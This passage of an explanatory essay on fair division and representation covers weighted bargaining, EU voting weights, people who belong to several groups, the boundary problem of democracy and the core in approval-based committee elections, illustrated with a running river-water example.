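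Barberà and Jackson compared their two models with the voting weights for EU governments in the Nice Treaty of 2000. The model with fixed-size blocs explained 96% of the variation in those weights, and population alone explained 81%. A draft constitution of 2003 instead used weights proportional to population. A close fit shows what the negotiators would have had to believe for their weights to be efficient, but not whether that belief was true. Barberà and Jackson suspect that the real situation is somewhere between their two models, because even Malta has more than one bloc but probably has fewer than Germany.

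Weights that maximise total expected utility can still leave small nations with no influence. If two nations have one bloc each and a third has seven, the best weights are 1, 1 and about 2.2, so the third nation wins every vote. The weights also depend on who speaks for a nation. A dictator's vote reveals little about what the people want, so a large dictatorship can deserve less weight than a small democracy.

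### A weight in a bargain is a share

Penrose argued for giving large nations less weight per head in votes, where a weight matters because it can change who wins. His reason doesn't apply to the division of the €420 million, because nobody needs to be decisive and the weights directly determine how much money each nation gets.

Barberà and Jackson's reason mostly doesn't apply to bargaining either. They reduce a large nation's weight because a large minority of its citizens may disagree with its vote. In a bargain, a nation's utility function can already include its members' losses, so reducing the weight as well would count the same disagreement twice. If all citizens should have the same effective weight, the nations' weights have to be proportional to population.

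Many real bargains take place in a body that could also vote. In *Bargaining in committees as an extension of Nash's bargaining theory*, Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano let any voting rule replace Nash's requirement of unanimity. The members look for an agreement that everyone can accept, but they all know that a coalition with enough votes could impose one. The result is a weighted Nash solution whose weights come from the voting rule.

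Under one further condition, the weights equal the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to voting. A member's index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that member turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In *Noncooperative Foundations of Bargaining Power in Committees*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) instead model the offers and replies directly and obtain the index as a limiting case.

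For the three nations, different voting rules give very different divisions:

| Voting rule | Nation of 1 million | Nation of 4 million | Nation of 9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | €140m | €140m | €140m |
| Votes of 1, 2 and 3, simple majority | €70m | €70m | €280m |
| Votes of 1, 4 and 9, simple majority | €0 | €0 | €420m |

If votes are proportional to population, the largest nation gets all the money, because it has 9 of the 14 votes and doesn't need anyone else's. Giving nations votes in proportion to population is therefore quite different from giving them bargaining weights in that proportion.

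Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives*, ask which voting rule suits a committee whose members represent groups of different sizes. One reasonable aim is for citizens to do equally well whether they send a delegate or bargain for themselves. To meet that aim in this example, the members' Shapley–Shubik indices would have to be 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. But three members can join in only six orders, so every index is a multiple of 1/6 and no voting rule can produce these values. Whoever designs the process would have to set the bargaining weights directly.

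In other models of bargaining under a voting rule, a nation's share of the money also need not match its share of the votes. Montero (2016), in *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting*, shows that expected payoffs are proportional to voting weights only under certain conditions. One is that every party belongs to at least one of the winning coalitions with the smallest total weight. If three nations have 1, 2 and 3 votes, the only such coalition leaves out the nation with 2 votes, so payoffs can't be proportional to votes.

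### Splitting and merging

Groups may also change their size in response to the rule. Suppose the nation of four million splits into two nations of two million each, and the weighted Nash solution again divides the €420 million.

| Rule | Weight before | Combined weight after | Money before | Combined money after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 2 | €140m | €210m |
| Square root | 2 | about 2.83 | €140m | about €174m |
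| Proportional | 4 | 4 | €120m | €120m |

Under the square-root rule, dividing in two raises the nation's total weight by about 41%. Its money rises by only 24%, because the total weight of all the nations also goes up. Dividing into 100 equal parts would multiply its weight by ten. Merging reduces weight, so if the nations of one and four million united, their combined weight would fall from 3 to about 2.24.

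Weights proportional to membership are the only size-based weights that ensure groups never gain total weight by splitting or merging. For example, a group of five million must have the same weight as groups of two and three million combined, which holds for all sizes only if each member adds the same amount. Proportional weights require counting the members, which is difficult when nobody has listed them.

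In a vote, though, extra weight for a divided nation can be justified. If four million people vote by coin toss, the winning side leads by about 1,600 votes on average. If they are split into two equal halves, the average lead is about 1,130 in each half, or 2,260 in total. The total is larger because the halves sometimes vote differently, which gives the council more information. A fixed square-root formula would also give extra weight to two halves that always vote the same way, even though counting them separately adds no information.

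Splitting a nation can also change its share when votes are proportional to population. Suppose the nation of nine million divides in half and a simple majority can still impose a deal. The votes become 1, 4, 4.5 and 4.5, so any two of the three largest nations can impose one. By the Shapley–Shubik index, the two halves together get €280 million, whereas the undivided nation got everything.

### The European Union's compromise

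In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws. The Council's *Qualified majority* describes the voting method used for about 80% of EU legislation. A proposal needs the support of at least 15 states, which together must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. The first test gives every state equal weight, and the second weights states by population.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the population figures for 2026. On these figures, the 13 smallest states can block a proposal together, although they contain fewer than 10% of the EU's people. Germany, France and Italy contain about 47%, but a blocking minority needs at least four states, so they can't block a proposal unless another state joins them, even one as small as Malta, which has 574,000 people.

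Some subjects still require unanimity, including foreign policy, the EU's long-term budget and the admission of new members, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting system*. Every state has the same formal power to refuse on these subjects. The veto over new members also discourages splitting, because a region that broke away couldn't count on getting a seat of its own.

The European Parliament uses degressive proportionality. Pukelsheim explains that under this rule, a member from a more populous state must represent more citizens than a member from a less populous one. According to European Interest, the treaty limits each state to between 6 and 96 seats. Malta currently has 6 and Germany has 96, so Germany has 16 times Malta's seats, with 145 times its population. Under a square-root rule, Germany would have about 12 times Malta's weight.

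| State | Share if all states count equally | Share by square root | Share of population | Share of Parliament's 720 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.7% | 10.0% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Poland | 3.7% | 6.7% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Sweden | 3.7% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Malta | 3.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Politicians have so far negotiated the seats without a fixed formula, and the result doesn't always fit the principle. On 2026 population figures, a Spanish member represents about 805,000 people and an Italian member about 785,000, though Italy has the larger population. The current seats are for 2024–2029, so they don't reflect the latest populations.

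Extra seats for small states also use up a limited total. CEP's *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament* (2026) calculates that admitting all the Western Balkan countries at once would take Parliament above its legal maximum of 751 seats, even though the region is fairly small. Parliament is supposed to propose a permanent method for allocating seats by the end of 2026. Muller (2024), in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, suggests a square-root rule with a minimum of six seats, combined with EU-wide party lists to restore equality between voters. Parliament's constitutional committee, in the *Report on the institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* (2025), wants seat allocation considered together with the Council's voting rule, which it would also change to improve the balance between large and small countries.

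### Should small nations get more than their share?

If the European Parliament's 720 seats were proportional to population, Malta would get one instead of six, and a single member couldn't represent both its government and its opposition. This is a good reason for a minimum number of seats, but it doesn't justify giving a small nation more money per citizen.

Small nations also worry that large ones will always outvote them, so many of their governments defend the veto. When eleven EU governments called for an end to obstructive vetoes in September 2026, six of the nine largest member states signed but only two of the nine smallest did. Müller (2026), who reports these figures in *Expanding EU majority voting is in the interest of small member states*, thinks the governments that defend the veto are mistaken.

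Müller argues that large states can put pressure on small ones to join policies they dislike. A large state that dislikes a policy can stay out, and the policy may fail without its resources. Majority voting changes this, because large states need small ones to form a majority and can sometimes lose to them. In the Council's public votes of 2025/26, Hungary was in the minority most often, followed by countries including Spain and Germany. Müller admits that these figures are weak evidence, since ministers usually vote only after securing a majority.

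The same worry is weaker in a Nash bargain, because no party can end up worse off than at the disagreement point. A small nation may still have higher costs per head, since it needs its own ministries and schoolbooks however few people it has, but the bargain can account for those costs without changing the weights. Suppose each of the three nations must spend €14 million on an office to carry out the deal. After those costs, the total gain is €378 million, and proportional weights divide it so that every citizen gains €27. The smallest nation receives €41 million instead of €30 million, and the other two can see that the extra money goes toward the cost of its office.

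## How can someone who belongs to several groups be counted only once?

Weighting groups in proportion to their membership treats people equally only if each person belongs to one group. A woman with two passports would add to the weight of two nations. Ben has a similar advantage because he lives with Ana and also fishes in a cooperative with Carla.

Suppose the household, the cooperative and Dan bargain over the 120 units of river water. Without Emil, who joined the cooperative in an earlier example, each group has two members and therefore a weight of 2. Dan has a weight of 1. The weighted Nash solution gives each group 48 units and Dan 24. If both groups split their water evenly, Ana and Carla get 24 units each, while Ben gets 24 from each group, for a total of 48.

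The weights add up to 5, but there are only four people. Each group counted its own members correctly, so the mistake shows up only when someone compares the two lists.

### Membership shares

A membership share is the fraction of a person that a group may count. Each person's shares must add up to one. If Ben has a share of one half in both the household and the cooperative, each group has 1.5 members, and the weights become 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Each group gets 45 units and Dan gets 30.

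The groups must also use the shares when they divide their water. Ana counts as a whole member of the household and Ben as half a member, so she gets 30 of its 45 units and he gets 15. He gets another 15 from the cooperative, where Carla gets 30. Everyone has 30 units again, but correcting only the weights or only the division inside the groups isn't enough:

| Weight of each group | Division inside each group | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan |
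|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Even | 24 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | By membership share | 32 | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| 1.5 | Even | 22.5 | 45 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 1.5 | By membership share | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The method works for any number of overlapping groups. The effective weight a person gets from one group is

group's weight × (person's share in the group ÷ total of all members' shares in the group)

If the group's weight equals the total of its members' shares, those two numbers cancel and leave the person's own share. Ben's shares then add up to an effective weight of one. As with nested groups, the result holds beyond the water example. If each group's utility is the geometric mean of its members' gains, weighted by their shares, the weighted product of these utilities is the ordinary Nash product for the four people.

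The same arithmetic shows when someone counts for too little. If the organisers had invited only the household and the cooperative, Dan's effective weight would be zero.

Everyone's total stays the same even if Ben's shares are unequal. If he counts as three quarters of a member of the household and one quarter of a member of the cooperative, the household gets 52.5 units, the cooperative gets 37.5, and each person still gets 30. This raises the question of why to include groups at all, since the four people in this example would have reached the same division with less arithmetic by bargaining as individuals.

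The groups matter when they use the water for different things. If the household waters a garden and the cooperative fills a fish pond, counting a quarter of Ben in the household instead of the cooperative moves 7.5 units from the pond to the garden. The groups also matter if one of them has its own rule for dividing what it receives, but then the shares no longer guarantee Ben 30 units.

### Who sets the shares?

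Splitting each person's weight equally among their groups is the easiest rule to apply, as long as everyone knows who belongs to what. But it favours groups whose members have no other ties. A choir of 20 people who each belong to four other groups would have a weight of 4, while a sect of 20 people who belong to nothing else would have 20. Each singer still counts as one full person, since the rest of their weight goes to their other groups. But the choir's leaders might start discouraging members from joining anything else, in order to raise the choir's weight.

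Ben could set his own shares. This can do harm when groups can outvote one another, though it seems harmless when the shares don't affect anyone's total. Suppose parties that together hold more than half the total weight can impose a deal, and the Shapley–Shubik index again determines how much each party gets. With weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, any two parties can impose a deal, so each party gets 40 units. Ben receives about 13 from each of his groups, or about 27 in total.

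If Ben declares himself entirely a member of the household, the weights become 2, 1 and 1. No deal can pass without the household, and its index rises from one third to two thirds. The household gets 80 units, so Ben receives 40. Carla and Dan get 20 each. Ben's shares still add up to one, but he has gained 13 units by changing how he declares his membership.

An outside body could set the shares from evidence, such as how much time Ben spends with each group. That would be harder to manipulate, but time is a poor measure of belonging. A sailor who spends ten months of the year at sea may still think he belongs mainly to his family.

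### Counting only what each set adds

One can separate what each group achieves from what its members could have achieved without it, instead of dividing Ben between his groups. Cooperative game theory does this with Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a set of players is the amount they can obtain together, minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla can each draw 10 units of water alone. Ana and Ben can draw 30 together because they share a pump, and Ben and Carla can draw 26 together because they share a boat. All three together can draw 50.

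| Set | Water it can obtain | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben or Carla alone | 10 | 10 each |
| Ana and Ben | 30 | 10 |
| Ben and Carla | 26 | 6 |
| Ana and Carla | 20 | 0 |
| All three | 50 | 4 |

The household's 30 units and the cooperative's 26 add up to 56, which is more than all three people can draw, because both figures include the 10 units that Ben can draw alone. The dividends include those 10 units only once and add up to 50.

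Splitting each dividend equally among the people in its set gives the Shapley value. Ben gets his own 10 units, half of the household's dividend, half of the cooperative's and a third of the dividend for all three people, for a total of about 19.3. Ana gets about 16.3 and Carla about 14.3. Ben still receives the most, but now because he improves two partnerships.

A dividend can be negative when members duplicate one another's contributions. In the earlier example of one pump and two cans of fuel, the pump with either can of fuel raises 60 units, so each pair has a dividend of 60. All three owners together still raise only 60, so their joint dividend is 60 − 120, or −60. The pump owner gets 30 from each pair and loses 20 to the negative dividend, which gives her 40, the same Shapley value as before.

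The method needs information about every possible set of people, of which there are 15 for four people and more than a trillion for 40. It also gives no dividend to groups that do not affect what people can obtain. When all four people must agree before anyone can draw water, only the set of all four has a dividend, so the household and the cooperative have none.

### When groups are meetings

Overlapping groups can also help people coordinate. *Conference structures and fair allocation rules* (Myerson, 1980) studies how the result of a cooperative game depends on which groups meet. A conference is any set of two or more players who might meet to plan together, and one player can attend several. Two players who never meet can still coordinate if a chain of overlapping conferences connects them.

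Myerson requires connected players to divide everything they could obtain together. He also requires each conference to benefit all its members equally, so that they would all lose the same amount if it stopped meeting. He proves that every game has exactly one rule for dividing the gains that meets both conditions.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla can obtain 60 units if at least two of them coordinate, but nothing alone. If only the household meets, Ana and Ben get 30 each and Carla gets nothing. If the cooperative then starts meeting too, Carla gains some amount x, so Ben must also gain x and end up with 30 + x. The same reasoning, starting from the cooperative and adding the household, shows that Ana must also get x. The total, 30 + 3x, must equal 60, so x is 10. Ben gets 40 units, and Ana and Carla get 10 each.

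Ben belongs to two groups, but he is counted only once. He gets more because Ana and Carla can't coordinate without him. If Ana and Carla began meeting by themselves, each of the three would get 20, so Ana and Carla would each gain 10 and Ben would lose 20.

Myerson also proves that a new conference never leaves its own members worse off, provided that separate coalitions can always do at least as well by merging. Outsiders can lose, as Ana did when the cooperative began to meet and her 30 units fell to 10.

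The rule requires comparing one person's gain with another's, which the Nash solution avoids. Myerson shows that one can weight people's gains before equalising them, and that each choice of weights again gives exactly one rule, but someone has to choose the weights. A more basic question is whether Ben should gain anything from his position. His 40 units may be a reasonable forecast of what he could extract as the only go-between, but they are hard to defend as a fair share of drinking water when all three people are equally thirsty.

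### Arriving with more than one group

The Owen value, which lets members of a group join one after another, normally requires that groups not overlap. In *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025), for example, each player belongs to exactly one group. Albizuri, Aurrecoechea and Zarzuelo extend the Owen value to groups that may overlap in *Configuration values* (2006). Like Owen, they use random orders of arrival, and they introduce a second value that can be seen as the dual of the first.

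Any extension of this kind has to decide when someone in two groups arrives. Take the river again, with all four people needed to obtain the 120 units, so that the last to arrive adds everything. The household, the cooperative and Dan arrive in random order, and the members of a group arrive in random order within it. Ben could arrive with whichever of his groups comes first, or he could wait for the other one:

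| When Ben arrives | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With his earlier group | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| With his later group | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

If Ben arrives with the first group, he is never the last person to arrive, because the second group still has to bring Ana or Carla. If he waits for the second group, he is last whenever he enters after his partner. A technical choice about the order therefore decides whether Ben gets nothing or twice as much as Ana. Neither result gives everyone 30 units, which is a reason to be careful with values for overlapping groups when the aim is to weight people equally.

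### Dividing a working week

Membership shares have a more literal meaning when members contribute something they can divide, such as time or money. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2010) gives each player one unit of resources to distribute among any number of coalitions. Each coalition earns an amount that depends on what its members contribute, and it can share its earnings only among those members.

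In one example, three players have two units of resources each, and a task needs three units. If each player can join only one coalition, they can complete only one task, because no two separate coalitions would both have enough resources. If one player instead forms a coalition with each of the other two and contributes one unit to each, they can complete two tasks.

Overlap can also make agreements easier to keep. If three players can complete only one task, and any two of them have enough resources for it, two players can push out a third who is getting a positive share of the payment and keep all of it themselves. If the three can complete two tasks, they can share the payment equally, and no player or pair can do better by leaving.

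Allowing overlap can also make a stable agreement impossible. Chalkiadakis and colleagues describe a player with nine units of resources and two players with one unit each. One type of task needs eight units and is worth 100, and another needs two units and is worth 1. Without overlap, the large player does the big task and the other two share the small one. If the large player can split its resources, it can use its spare unit to replace either small player in the small task. Then, however the three divide the payoffs, some of them can do better by leaving the agreement.

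It's less obvious what leaving means when people belong to several groups. If Ben withdraws from one joint project, his partner may or may not let him stay in another. Chalkiadakis and colleagues define three versions of the core, the set of agreements that no group of players would want to abandon:

- In the conservative core, players who change any of their contributions expect nothing more from coalitions that include people outside their breakaway group.
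- In the refined core, they still receive their agreed share from any coalition whose contributions they leave unchanged.
- In the optimistic core, they can also reduce a contribution and keep whatever remains after the other members have received what they were promised.

One of their examples, with Carla and Ben as the players, shows the difference between the conservative core and the refined core. Carla has four days to spare and Ben has six. A five-day job pays £15 and a four-day job pays £10. They do two five-day jobs together. Ben puts four days into the first and receives £8, and puts two days into the second and receives £7, for a total of £15. If he left the first job, he could use those four days to do a four-day job alone for £10. He wouldn't do this if Carla then excluded him from the second job as well, so the agreement is in the conservative core. If she let him keep his £7,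 he would have £17, so the agreement isn't in the refined core.

For games made up of tasks like these, Chalkiadakis and colleagues show that checking whether an agreement is stable is coNP-complete under all three definitions. Anyone can prove an agreement unstable by pointing to a better alternative, but nobody knows a fast general method for confirming that none exists. The corresponding problem without overlap is also coNP-complete, so overlap is not the only source of the difficulty. The proof for overlapping coalitions needs only one player, who must work out whether another mix of jobs would earn more.

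In this model, players set their own shares by deciding where to work, and the limit of one unit stops anyone from using the same hour twice. That suits a farmer who divides her week between two cooperatives. But people don't use up their membership of a family or a nation, so Ben is still fully a husband when he goes fishing.

### An exponential rule for membership shares

Riday, Shajalal and Stevens (2026), in *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations*, try to calculate shares from how well a person works with each group. They take the groups as given and start with the Harsanyi dividend of each pair of people, which is negative if the two duplicate each other's work. A person's signal for a group is the sum of that person's dividends with every other member.

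Dividing each signal by the total can produce shares below zero or above 100%. In one example, a legislator sits on a finance committee and a budget committee. Her pair dividends on the finance committee are 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to a signal of 0.8. On the budget committee they are 0.5 and −0.6, which add up to −0.1. Dividing each signal by the total of 0.7 gives shares of about 114% and −14%.

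No other common denominator helps. It would have to be positive to give the finance committee a positive share, and negative to do the same for the budget committee. Riday and colleagues therefore turn each signal into a positive number before dividing:

share in a group = e^(β × signal for that group) ÷ sum of e^(β × signal) over all the person's groups

The formula is a softmax, in which the positive number β controls how strongly a difference in signals affects the shares. With β = 1, the legislator's shares are about 71% for finance and 29% for budget.

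Riday and colleagues derive this formula from several requirements. The shares must always be positive, add up to one and change continuously with the signals. They can depend on the groups' signals but not on their names, and the ratio between two groups' shares can't depend on which other groups are in the comparison. The exponential comes from a requirement about evidence from separate colleagues. Each group has a positive factor that determines its share, and if its members fall into two separate sets, the group's factor must be the product of the two sets' factors. Since the signals add while the factors multiply, a continuous rule has to be exponential. They call the product requirement a substantive modelling choice that doesn't follow from game theory alone. β must be positive because working better with a group should increase a person's share in it.

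The proof that no rule except the exponential formula meets all the requirements applies only to people who belong to at least two groups. One of those groups must also have at least two other members, including someone who shares no other group with them. Ben doesn't qualify, because Ana is the only other member of his household and Carla is the only other member of his cooperative. Riday and colleagues give an example with this structure. When the signals are 1 and 0, the exponential formula with β = 1 gives the stronger group a share of 73%, but another rule that meets all the requirements gives it 58%.

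The requirements don't determine the size of β either. The legislator's shares are almost equal when β is close to zero, while the finance committee gets about 94% when β = 3. Someone still has to decide how unequal the shares should be, but they can do it by choosing one number instead of arguing about each person.

The signals can also count the same colleague twice. Another legislator in the example sits on the finance, budget and rules committees, and one of her colleagues sits on both finance and budget. Their pair dividend of 0.5 raises her signals for both committees. With β = 1, the rules committee's share is about 19%. If half the dividend counted towards each committee instead, the share would be about 24%.

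The formula attributes a person's standing to groups but doesn't determine how to divide what the groups gain. If 71% of Ben's standing went to the household and 29% to the cooperative, the household would get about 51 units of water in the original bargain and the cooperative about 39, but Ben would still have 30. The formula also measures how useful people are to a group, not how much they belong to it. A grandfather who needs constant care might have a low signal for his family and a high one for his bowls club, but few people would conclude that his claims belong mostly to the club.

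### Discounting people who share groups

Some funding rules also adjust for shared groups, but they do it for one pair of people at a time. They build on quadratic funding, in which a central fund adds money to private donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one person gives £4, the project receives £4 and the fund adds nothing. If Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan give £1 each, it receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or £16, so the fund adds £12. Multiplying out the square splits that £12 into £2 for each of the six pairs of donors.

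This rewards broad support, but people who already act together can make support look broader than it is. Joel Miller, Glen Weyl and Leon Erichsen have proposed rules that discount support from people who share groups. In a simplified version, each pair of supporters who share a group might attract £1 from the fund instead of £2. Ana and Ben share a household, and Ben and Carla share the cooperative, so the discount applies to two pairs and the fund would add £10 instead of £12.

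The fund would add £6 less without Dan's donation and £4 less without Ben's. Belonging to two groups doubled Ben's weight in the uncorrected water bargain, but here it gives him less weight than Dan.

This makes sense in funding because support from two strangers is probably better evidence of wide benefit than support from a married couple, just as two halves of a nation that always vote alike provide no more information than one half would. But that reason doesn't apply to the river, because having a wife and some fishing partners doesn't reduce Ben's need for water. A discount also encourages people to hide their memberships, whereas whole-member weights encourage them to join more groups.

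### Might Ben have more at stake?

Ben's 48 units may not be a mistake after all, because someone with many ties may have more to lose. If a dam dries up the river, Ben could lose both his garden and his income from fishing, while Dan loses only his garden.

If a rule adds up utilities, both losses can go into Ben's utility and his weight can stay at one. But the Nash solution is scale invariant, so doubling the value of every unit of water to Ben wouldn't give him any more water. If the organisers want him to have more because each unit matters more to him, they have to use the weights.

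Someone who belongs to several groups doesn't always have to be counted only once. Suppose Ben must put 12 units of water into the fish pond before he gets any benefit from the rest. The total gain is then 108 units, or 27 per person, so Ben receives 39 units and the others receive 27 each. As with the small nation's office costs, nobody's weight has to change.

The number of groups someone belongs to is a poor measure of what they stand to lose. Dan belongs to neither group, but if the river is his only source of drinking water, he may have more at stake than Ben. If the household and the cooperative both report Ben's lost drinking water, they are reporting the same loss twice. Ben's membership in a second group is a reason to count him for more only if that group reports a loss the first one left out, such as his fishing income.

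If the organisers still think Ben should have a larger weight, they can let his membership shares add up to 1.2. He would then get about 34 units, and the others about 29 each. Unlike the 48 units he got by accident, this figure is the organisers' open choice, and Dan can ask them to justify it.

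## What can be done when it is unclear which groups exist or who belongs to them?

Membership shares can divide Ben between his household and the cooperative only if everyone already agrees that both groups exist and that he belongs to them. Suppose Emil comes to the meeting about the river and says the cooperative should have counted him too. The others might be unsure how to answer for quite different reasons:

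- They may not know the facts. The cooperative keeps a signed register, but nobody can find it.
- Membership may be vague. There is no register, and Emil used to fish with the others every week but now comes twice a summer. Everyone can know this and still disagree, because "member" has no exact limit.
- They may disagree about whether the group exists. Dan says there is no cooperative, only some people who share a boat.

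Missing facts are the easiest to deal with, at least in principle. Suppose Emil gets a share of the river only if he signed the register. If he did, five people get 24 units each, and if he didn't, four people get 30 each. The organisers can give the other four 24 units each now and hold back the last 24. When the register is found, either Emil gets that water or the others get 6 more units each. Counting him as half a person in the meantime would be worse, because that answer is certain to be wrong. But if membership is vague, there is no register to wait for, and counting him as half a person may be as reasonable as any other answer.

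### A vote on who may vote

A vote to settle who belongs to a group already needs a list of voters, and a vote on that list would need another list. So if democracy means that the people rule, the people can't decide democratically who they are. Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem of democratic theory in 1983.

In the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence, English people living in Scotland could vote but Scots living in England couldn't. A vote of the whole United Kingdom might have gone differently. The UK could have held an earlier vote on which electorate to use, but only by assuming that the whole UK was the right body to ask.

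A bargain that needs everyone's consent favours whoever is already on the list. If the four people must all agree before Emil can join, any of them can refuse, and each would save 6 units by keeping him out. If Emil starts on the list, he can refuse to leave it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin describes a similar pattern in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, where voters have a reason to resist extending the vote because each new voter dilutes their power. In nineteenth-century Britain, middle-class people who had won the vote wanted to preserve institutions they had once attacked.

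### Counting everyone a decision affects

One way to avoid the endless series of votes is to find a principle for deciding who belongs on the list. The best-known candidate is the all-affected principle, that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024) explain in *The All-Affected Principle* that many people like it because it is simple.

The principle is hard to apply because who is affected by a decision can depend on who makes it. Suppose a group is choosing between a dam and a canal, and Emil has a well downstream. The dam would dry up his well, but the canal wouldn't affect him. So whether the decision affects Emil depends on what the others choose, which may depend on whether he has a say. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. That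 removes the circularity, but it would give almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything.

Robert Nozick gave a well-known counterexample in 1974. Four men propose to the same woman, and her answer greatly affects all four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. A defender of the principle can reply that her marriage isn't a collective decision. That reply requires a way to tell which decisions are collective, and Dan may think that decisions about his own stretch of the river are as private as the decision whom to marry.

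Nozick's example also suggests that people can have a stake in a decision without having a right to block it. A bargain can protect Emil by ruling out plans that would dry up his well, or by requiring the others to compensate him, without making him a party who can end the talks by refusing.

In *The Boundary Problem and the Value of Democracy*, Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that we can't determine who should be included in a democracy without first determining what makes democracy valuable. Who should be included in bargaining also seems to depend on what makes bargaining valuable, because the people who could wreck an agreement aren't always the ones who stand to gain or lose from it.

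The principle also treats people as either affected or not, though a dam might ruin one farmer and mildly annoy another. Some writers would therefore make inclusion a matter of degree by giving people votes in proportion to what they have at stake.

### Counting members by degree

Game theorists have studied partial membership since the 1970s, when Jean-Pierre Aubin and Dan Butnariu developed the theory of fuzzy coalitions. An ordinary coalition either includes a player or doesn't, but a player can take part in a fuzzy coalition to any degree from zero (not at all) to one (fully).

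This suits Ben's case if nobody can say exactly how far he belongs to each group. Let him count to degree m in the cooperative, alongside Carla, and to degree 1 − m in the household, alongside Ana. These degrees work like membership shares, so each group gets 30 units of water for every whole member it counts:

cooperative's water = 30 × (1 + m)

household's water = 30 × (2 − m)

If the groups divide their water by degree too, everyone still gets 30 units, whatever m is.

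A yes-or-no rule gives very different results for the groups. Suppose Ben counts entirely towards whichever group he belongs to more.

| Ben's degree in the cooperative | Cooperative, by degree | Household, by degree | Cooperative, yes or no | Household, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 36 | 54 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.49 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.51 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 54 | 36 | 60 | 30 |

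Changing the estimate of Ben's membership from 0.49 to 0.51 moves 0.6 units of water if he counts by degree, but 30 units if he counts as all or nothing. People will fight over a small difference in the evidence if the cooperative's fish pond depends on it. Nobody can tell whether Ben is 0.49 or 0.51 of a member, which is the usual objection to counting by degree, but this matters much less when the difference moves only 0.6 units.

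Setting a separate threshold for each group can also count a person twice or leave them out. Suppose m is 0.5. If each group includes everyone whose degree of membership is at least 0.4, Ben counts twice, but if the threshold is 0.6, he doesn't count at all.

Fuzzy coalitions don't always make results change smoothly, though. In an earlier example, Ana and Ben could each draw 10 units alone, or 30 together with their shared pump. Suppose Ana takes part fully and Ben to degree 0.6. In one class of games that Butnariu studied, players cooperate only with others who take part to exactly the same degree, so Ana and Ben would get no benefit from the pump and would draw 10 + 6, or 16 units. Raising Ben's degree from 0.999 to 1 would then make the total jump from about 20 to 30. It seems more natural to let them use the pump together 60% of the time and let Ana work alone for the rest, which gives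 18 + 4, or 22 units, when Ben's degree is 0.6.

Degrees of membership are also more harmful when they determine how much a person counts overall. If Emil counted as half a person on the list, he would get about 13 units and the others about 27 each, even though he needs as much drinking water as they do, however loose his connection with the cooperative.

### Protecting groups that nobody has named

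Counting Ben as a partial member doesn't help if Dan denies that the cooperative exists, because the method needs a list of groups. Another approach needs no such list and protects any large enough set of people who want the same thing. Researchers have worked out this idea in most detail for elections in which voters can approve any number of candidates and several candidates win.

Suppose 100 residents have to choose 10 projects for the riverbank, all of which cost the same. The quota is then 10 residents per project. A choice of projects satisfies justified representation if, whenever 10 residents all approve the same project, at least one of them approves at least one of the winners.

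That guarantee is stronger than it sounds because it applies to every possible set of 10 people. If 30 people approve a new jetty, at most nine of them can end up with no winning project they like, because 10 such people would violate the rule. The 30 don't have to register as a group or prove that they are a community.

Extended justified representation guarantees larger sets of people more representation. Suppose 100 residents are choosing ten projects. For any whole number L, if 10 × L residents all approve the same L projects, at least one of those residents must approve at least L of the winners. Now suppose 60 residents approve the same ten park projects and the other 40 approve the same ten harbour projects. If the projects with the most approvals win, all ten winners are park projects. Justified representation requires at least one harbour project, while the extended form requires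 six park projects and four harbour projects.

Both rules still depend on people agreeing about particular projects, but some groups have a looser common interest. Suppose 10 anglers, 10 rowers and 10 swimmers each get one small project that only they like. Anglers and rowers would both like a jetty, rowers and swimmers a clubhouse, and swimmers and anglers a footpath. If the jetty, clubhouse and footpath replaced the three small projects, all 30 people would have two projects they like instead of one. Extended justified representation doesn't require this replacement, because there is no project that all 30 approve.

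The core does require it. In this setting, any set of residents may object by proposing its own list, with one project per 10 members. A choice of projects is in the core if no set can propose a list that every member strictly prefers. The anglers, rowers and swimmers can propose three projects, so they have a valid objection, though nobody would have thought of them as a group beforehand.

### Does a stable choice always exist?

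For years, nobody knew whether every election of this kind had at least one outcome in the core. Peters (2025), in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*, proved that one exists when there are at most eight places or at most 15 candidates. In May 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, proved the same for elections with at most seven different ballots among all the voters. In September, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that every such election has an outcome in the core. They also gave a method for finding one in polynomial time, meaning that the computation required does not grow exponentially with the size of the election.

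Their proof uses imaginary payments. Each resident has one token, spends part of it on winning projects they approve and keeps the rest in reserve. The payments must meet three conditions:

- Nobody pays more for any one project than they keep in reserve.
- No winning project collects more than 10 tokens.
- The supporters of each losing project hold fewer than 10 tokens in reserve between them.

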